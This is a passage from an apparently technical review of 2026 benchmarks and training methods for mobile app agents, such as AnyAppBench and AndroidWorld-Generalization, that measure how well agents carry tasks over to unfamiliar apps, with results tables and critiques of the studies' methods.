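Gurbuz and colleagues also tested the agent on 100 longer tasks in OpenApps, with a larger model planning the steps and the small one carrying them out. After training on varied desktops, the number completed rose from 3 to 15, which is unlikely to be chance, so the training carried over to synthetic web apps that the agent hadn't trained on. We can't tell whether the variety was responsible, because they report no agent trained on the same number of clicks from desktops with one fixed look.

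## AnyAppBench and AndroidWorld-Generalization: testing on unseen apps

OpenApps changed an app's colours, fonts and text but kept its buttons and workflow the same. Switching to another clock app is a larger change, because the button for a new alarm may be in a different corner and open a different kind of time picker. AndroidWorld can't measure how agents handle that change because it ties every task to particular apps. Favreau and colleagues counted five systems that scored 100% on it, but any of them might still fail to set an alarm in a clock app it has never used.

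Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents on unseen apps. AnyAppBench runs the same task in several apps. AndroidWorld-Generalization keeps some apps out of training and tests the agent on them.

### One alarm, six clock apps

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AnyAppBench. If the task is to set an alarm for 6 PM, the instruction, the phone's starting state and the condition for success (an alarm at 6 PM that is switched on) are the same in all six of the benchmark's clock apps, but the time picker may be a dial, a keypad or a scrolling list.

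The team wrote a separate program to check each combination of task and app, because apps store their data differently. Two of the clock apps save alarms where a program can read them. For the other clock apps, the program checks the final screen.

The benchmark covers ten categories: to-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars, text messages, file managers, maps, contacts and clocks. Each category has ten task templates. Of the 100 templates, 48 come from AndroidWorld and 52 are new, such as forwarding a message thread or adding a world clock. The benchmark uses 52 apps, 11 from AndroidWorld and 41 new. Every template runs in every app of its category, which gives 520 template-app pairs. The team kept a pair only if a person could finish the task with the same six actions the agent has. It chose the apps before testing any agent.

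Two measures summarise an agent's results. If SR(a) is its success rate in app a, then

Δ = mean of SR(a) over the new apps − mean of SR(a) over the original apps,

σ = standard deviation of SR(a) across the new apps.

Every app counts equally. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the clock tasks in the original app and 70%, 50% and 30% in three new ones. The mean over the new apps is 50%, so Δ is −30 points, and σ is about 16 points. Δ measures the average loss from changing the app, and σ measures how much the result depends on which new app is used.

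### How much agents lost

The test covered 13 agents, with three runs per pair. Eleven agents worked from the instruction alone and completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points (interval 9.1 to 14.1). The other two paired a large commercial model with a separate model that chose where to tap. All 13 did worse in the new apps, on both the inherited and the newly written templates.

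| Agent | Inherited templates, original apps | Inherited templates, new apps | New templates, original apps | New templates, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5% | 28.8% | 39.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 46.0% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 31.4% |

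The interval comes from resampling individual results, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of apps, only 11 of which are original. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the interval implies, but its direction is well supported. On the inherited templates, the 13 agents together did better in the original apps than in the average new app in all ten categories. On the newly written templates, they did so in every category except maps.

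Tran and colleagues observe that the agents with the best scores in the original apps lost the most points. This is partly because an agent that starts at 21% can't lose 29 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro kept 64% of its success rate on the inherited templates, close to the average agent's 71%. UI Voyager-4B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, kept only 53%.

In the original apps, UI Voyager completed 53.9% of the inherited tasks but only 23.2% of the newly written ones, so its high score depended on the tasks as well as the apps. Tuning on AndroidWorld's tasks would produce this pattern. Tran and colleagues mention that several of the 13 agents were tuned on them, without naming which. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored about the same on both kinds of task in the original apps, and its score fell when the apps changed.

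The average loss was also nearly the same for inherited templates (13.3 points) and new ones (13.8 points). The team takes this as evidence that the change of app caused the loss, not how the tasks were written. That's a fair conclusion, but it doesn't explain why agents scored lower on the new apps. Agents may know the original apps from training, or the new apps may be harder. Either would lower scores on both kinds of template.

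### Are the new apps simply harder?

The clock category shows how much the app matters. On its seven newly written templates, four of which involve alarms, the 13 agents averaged 87% in Google Clock, 57% in Chrono and 18% in Clock You.

Some of these differences seem to have little to do with understanding an unfamiliar interface. In Chrono, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.1 failed all 30 of their attempts, while much smaller models completed more than half of theirs. When a separate model chose where to tap, the same two models succeeded in 93% and 77% of attempts. They could evidently work out the steps but had trouble carrying out the actions in that app.

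In a music player called SicMu Neo, all 13 agents, from the 4-billion-parameter model to Gemini with its separate pointing model, scored exactly 20% on the inherited templates. Because the agents differ so much in ability, the identical scores are more likely to come from the app or its checks than from the agents. People had confirmed that each task was possible, but the paper doesn't include an audit of the program checks, and it acknowledges that they may miss acceptable solutions.

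The team also didn't measure how long people take in each app or how often they make mistakes, which would show whether the new apps are inherently harder. The selection may even have favoured awkward apps, because the team looked for varied interfaces and dropped candidates that resembled apps already on the list.

Inconsistent labels make the results somewhat uncertain. The benchmark's inventory lists Clock as the original app and Google Clock as new, but the results tables mark Google Clock as the original. Agents did far better in Google Clock, and since there are only 11 original apps, switching the two would change the average loss by roughly 5 points. The paper's two lists of templates also differ on which finance and music tasks come from AndroidWorld.

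The second measure, σ, was typically between 20 and 37 points. It is large partly because it covers apps from all ten categories, so it includes the difference between hard calendar tasks and easy messaging tasks. Chance also increases σ. In a file manager, the inherited templates give only six attempts per agent, and at a true success rate of 50% the standard error of six attempts is 20 points.

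### Would a plan help?

An agent might fail in a new app because it doesn't know what steps the task requires. To test this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task from the instruction alone. For the alarm task, the list might be to open the clock app, create an alarm, set it to 6 PM and save it. Five agents then attempted the tasks with and without the lists.

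In the messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks categories, the lists raised success from 37.8% to 40.9%. The gain was 6.2 points in the original apps and 2.3 in the new ones, so the measured gap between them grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points, though the uncertainty is too large to be sure that the true gap widened. In the other five categories, the lists lowered success from 18.3% to 14.8%. Over all 5,165 pairs of runs, 402 attempts went from failure to success and 431 went from success to failure.

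The lists didn't close the gap, which suggests that agents struggle less with knowing the general steps than with carrying them out in a particular app, such as finding the button for a new alarm. But one model wrote all the lists without seeing an app, and some may have been incomplete or wrong, so better lists might still help.

The team also had Gemini and a Qwen model each sort the failed runs by cause: planning errors, errors in finding or hitting the right element, a mixture of the two, faults in the agent's own software, faults in the app or the check, and unknown. Gemini classed most failures as planning errors, while Qwen classed most as element errors or faults in the agent's software. The two models agreed on only 25.9% of the runs.

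People labelled the causes of 559 failed runs, and Gemini's labels matched theirs on 45.1% of runs and Qwen's on 36.4%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.13 for Qwen. When the six causes were merged into two broad groups, Gemini matched people on 75.3% of runs, but kappa was still only 0.35. Only one person labelled each run, so we don't know how often two people would agree. Both models attributed failures to planning somewhat less often in new apps, but given these limits, we can't say with much confidence why agents fail there.

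Tran and colleagues state that they test fixed agents, not strict generalisation to unseen apps. Nobody outside the companies knows which apps the commercial models saw in training, and the same is generally true of the models trained for interfaces. Many of the new apps are open source, with screenshots and documentation online, so some may have been in the training data. If so, the measured loss would underestimate the loss on truly unseen apps.

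### Holding apps out of training

The second design controls part of what the agent learns. In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built AndroidWorld-Generalization by splitting AndroidWorld's tasks into training and test sets in three ways. The test sets contain new parameters, new templates or new apps, which correspond to the first three senses of "unseen" in the background section.

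*AndroidWorld* (2024) reports that its benchmark offers millions of distinct goals, but Gu and colleagues found that 38 of the 116 templates gave the same task regardless of the random seed. They used only the remaining 78.

UI-TARS-7B was trained by reinforcement learning in the real apps on emulated phones. The agent made eight attempts at each task and earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table shows the gain in success rate after 500 training steps with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method.

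| Held out from training | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain, GRPO | Gain, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,149, from 78 templates in 17 apps | 234, from the same templates | +21.8 | +17.1 |
| Templates | 836, from 57 templates in 14 apps | 54, from 18 other templates in the same apps | +15.7 | +15.7 |
| Apps | 905, from 62 templates in 12 apps | 48, from 16 templates in 5 other apps | +8.3 | +8.3 |

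The paper's abstract gives 26.1 points for new parameters, alongside the same 15.7 and 8.3, but the 26.1 comes from a longer run that introduced tasks in order of difficulty and was tested on all 116 templates. A fair comparison uses 21.8, 15.7 and 8.3.

The gains get smaller as the test moves further from training. Scores on the training tasks also kept rising after scores on the held-out templates and apps levelled off, a sign that the agent was learning things specific to its training apps. The exact ordering of the gains is uncertain, though. On unseen apps, successes rose from 9 to 13 in 48 attempts, a gain of about one standard error if the two tests are treated as independent. Even the difference between the gains of 21.8 and 8.3 points is less than twice its standard error. PPO gave the same ordering, but it was tested on the same tasks, so this result doesn't show whether the ordering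 would hold on other apps.

The five held-out apps also contribute unequally to the score for unseen apps. Of the 16 templates, the recipe app Broccoli has eight, the to-do app Tasks has four, OsmAnd has two, and Clock and Audio Recorder have one each. Half of the score therefore comes from Broccoli. AnyAppBench avoids this by giving every app equal weight.

The apps are unseen only in the sense that they were not used in the reinforcement learning. UI-TARS had already learned from a large collection of annotated recordings, some of which may have come from the same or similar apps. Comparing scores on the same tasks before and after the reinforcement learning reduces this problem, because earlier exposure would raise both scores.

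Gu and colleagues looked at templates that the agent failed before training and completed afterwards, to find out which skills had transferred. One unseen template asked the agent to delete a recipe from a list. The agent had never practised that task, but it had practised searching for a food by name, which also requires finding the right entry in a list.

### Practising in the new app

An agent could also learn a new app after deployment. Gu and colleagues took the agent that had trained for 500 steps on the 12 training apps and trained it for another 50 steps, using eight practice tasks from each held-out app. Training a separate copy of the agent for each app raised success on the 48 test tasks by 10.4 points, from 27.1% to 37.5%, or five more tasks. Training one copy on all five apps together raised it by 6.3 points, or three tasks.

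The practice tasks used the test's 16 templates with different parameters, so after the extra training the test measured something closer to the first row of the table, where gains are largest, rather than success in an unseen app. The practice also needed a program to check each result, and a user's newly installed app doesn't come with one.

*CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, lets the agent keep notes as well as change its weights. The notes record when a procedure applies, how to carry it out, what tends to go wrong and how to confirm that the task is done. A filter stops notes with app names, button labels or coordinates from passing between apps. It would allow "check that the alarm is switched on before finishing" but reject "tap the plus sign at the bottom".

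During practice in a new app, the system tries several versions of the notes on the same tasks and keeps those that lead to more successful attempts. It also updates a small set of added weights with a method like GRPO, comparing only attempts that used the same task and the same notes. Without that restriction, the agent might get credit for an attempt that succeeded because its notes were better.

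On the 48 test tasks from AndroidWorld-Generalization, the results were as follows.

| Practice in the new app | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| None, but with notes from the training apps | 28.8% |
| Notes only | 35.0% |
| Weights only | 37.5% |
| Notes and weights | 45.0% |

The first and fourth figures come from the earlier paper, and Guo and colleagues ran the other three, averaging five runs. Notes and weights together scored 7.5 points higher than weights alone, a gap of between three and four tasks, but the two results come from different papers. The variation between the five runs was under 2 points, but that doesn't measure how the results would change with other apps.

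The team's second test, which is more demanding and more informative, used AndroidWorld Plus, a combination of AndroidWorld and apps from two other benchmarks, with 12 training apps and 13 held-out ones. In each held-out app, the practice tasks and the test tasks came from different templates. An agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38.6% on 105 test attempts without practice, 40.0% after practice that changed only its weights, 48.1% when practice changed only its notes, and 52.9% when it changed both.

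Six of the 13 held-out apps share a category with a training app, and seven don't. The gain was very different in the two groups.

| Held-out apps | No practice | Weights only | Notes only | Notes and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category appears in training (6) | 47.2% | 53.7% | 63.9% | 70.4% |
| Category absent from training (7) | 29.4% | 25.5% | 31.4% | 34.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 54 attempts in the first group and 51 in the second, so practice added 12 or 13 successes in familiar categories of app and two or three in unfamiliar ones. The second gain could easily be chance. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the agent can only use notes from training apps in the same category. The result still suggests that an agent that has practised in one calendar app will find a second calendar app much easier than its first finance app.

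Reinforcement learning alone can stall in a new app because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. In one practice run in Chrome, every attempt failed for 11 rounds. In the twelfth, a quarter of the attempts using a revised version of the notes succeeded, which gave GRPO successes to learn from. This is a single example, but it would explain why changing only the weights achieved so little on AndroidWorld Plus. Practice took an average of 9 to 10 GPU hours per app, which is practical for a company's booking system but less so for every app on a user's phone.

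### UI-Mem: notes during training

*UI-Mem* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent notes while it is still training on its original apps. Its memory stores workflows, short skills and common mistakes as templates with blanks, such as "send an email to [name]". In each group of attempts, some get the full notes, some get only the outline of the workflow and some get nothing. This makes each group more likely to contain both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. As the agent improves on a task, the system gives it notes less often.

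On AndroidWorld, the 8-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 47.6% to 66.8% without notes at test time, compared with 53.0% for ordinary GRPO. The team already considers AndroidWorld's tasks to be outside its training data, but it added a stricter test on Bluecoins, Cantook, Maps.me, Pi-Music and Zoom, five apps from the nine-app phone benchmark AndroidLab that were absent from that data. Even without notes, the trained agent did at least as well as the untrained model in each app. Notes from the training apps improved its results further, especially in Maps.me and Bluecoins, a finance app.

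This is thin evidence that notes can carry over to new apps. AndroidLab has 138 tasks in its nine apps, or about 15 per app, so one extra success raises an app's score by 6 or 7 points. The comparison is also with the untrained model, not with an agent trained by ordinary GRPO, so the gains in those five apps may have come from reinforcement learning in general and not from using notes during training.

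CoAdapt-GUI gives more reason for caution about notes from other apps. The notes added less than 2 points by themselves on AndroidWorld-Generalization, and 9.3 points on AndroidWorld Plus when the app category was familiar.

### What the two designs can establish

AnyAppBench replaces the app but keeps the goal fixed, so a drop in performance can't come from a different task. This works with any agent, including commercial models whose training is secret. But the method can't separate an agent's dependence on familiar apps from the difficulty of the new ones.

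Holding apps out of training lets researchers test an agent on the same apps before and after training, so differences in app difficulty don't affect the comparison. This measures how much training helped on apps it didn't include. It can't show whether the agent could do the same task in a familiar app, because the held-out apps have different tasks. The method also requires control over training, which restricts it to open models. AndroidWorld has few apps, so Gu and colleagues had only five to test.

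Combining the two would remove most of these weaknesses. Researchers could train an agent in AnyAppBench's original apps only, test it in both sets of apps before and after, and calculate

D = [ψ_new(after) − ψ_new(before)] − [ψ_orig(after) − ψ_orig(before)],

where ψ is the success rate in the new or the original apps. Suppose that training raised success from 30% to 60% in the original apps and from 25% to 35% in the new ones. AnyAppBench alone would report a gap of 25 points, but 5 of those points were there before training. D is 10 − 30 = −20 points, the part of the gap that the training created.

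### Agents trained on synthetic environments

None of the 13 agents in AnyAppBench comes from the projects that train mainly on synthetic environments, although some commercial models may have had such training. Gu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues and the UI-Mem team all trained their agents in real apps on emulated phones. So neither design has yet tested an agent known to have learned mostly from generated apps, predicted screens or copies of real apps.

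The test would be easy to run with *Trace2World*'s agent, which trained only in mock copies of other apps. Running AnyAppBench three times before that training and three times after it would take 3,120 attempts, and the benchmark's apps already run on an emulator.

Such an agent would also help settle whether AnyAppBench's new apps are harder, because it would have trained on neither the original apps nor the new ones. If practice in mock apps teaches general skills, success should rise by similar amounts in both sets. A gap between the sets that existed before training and stayed the same afterwards would then suggest that the new apps are harder, or that the base model already knew the original ones.
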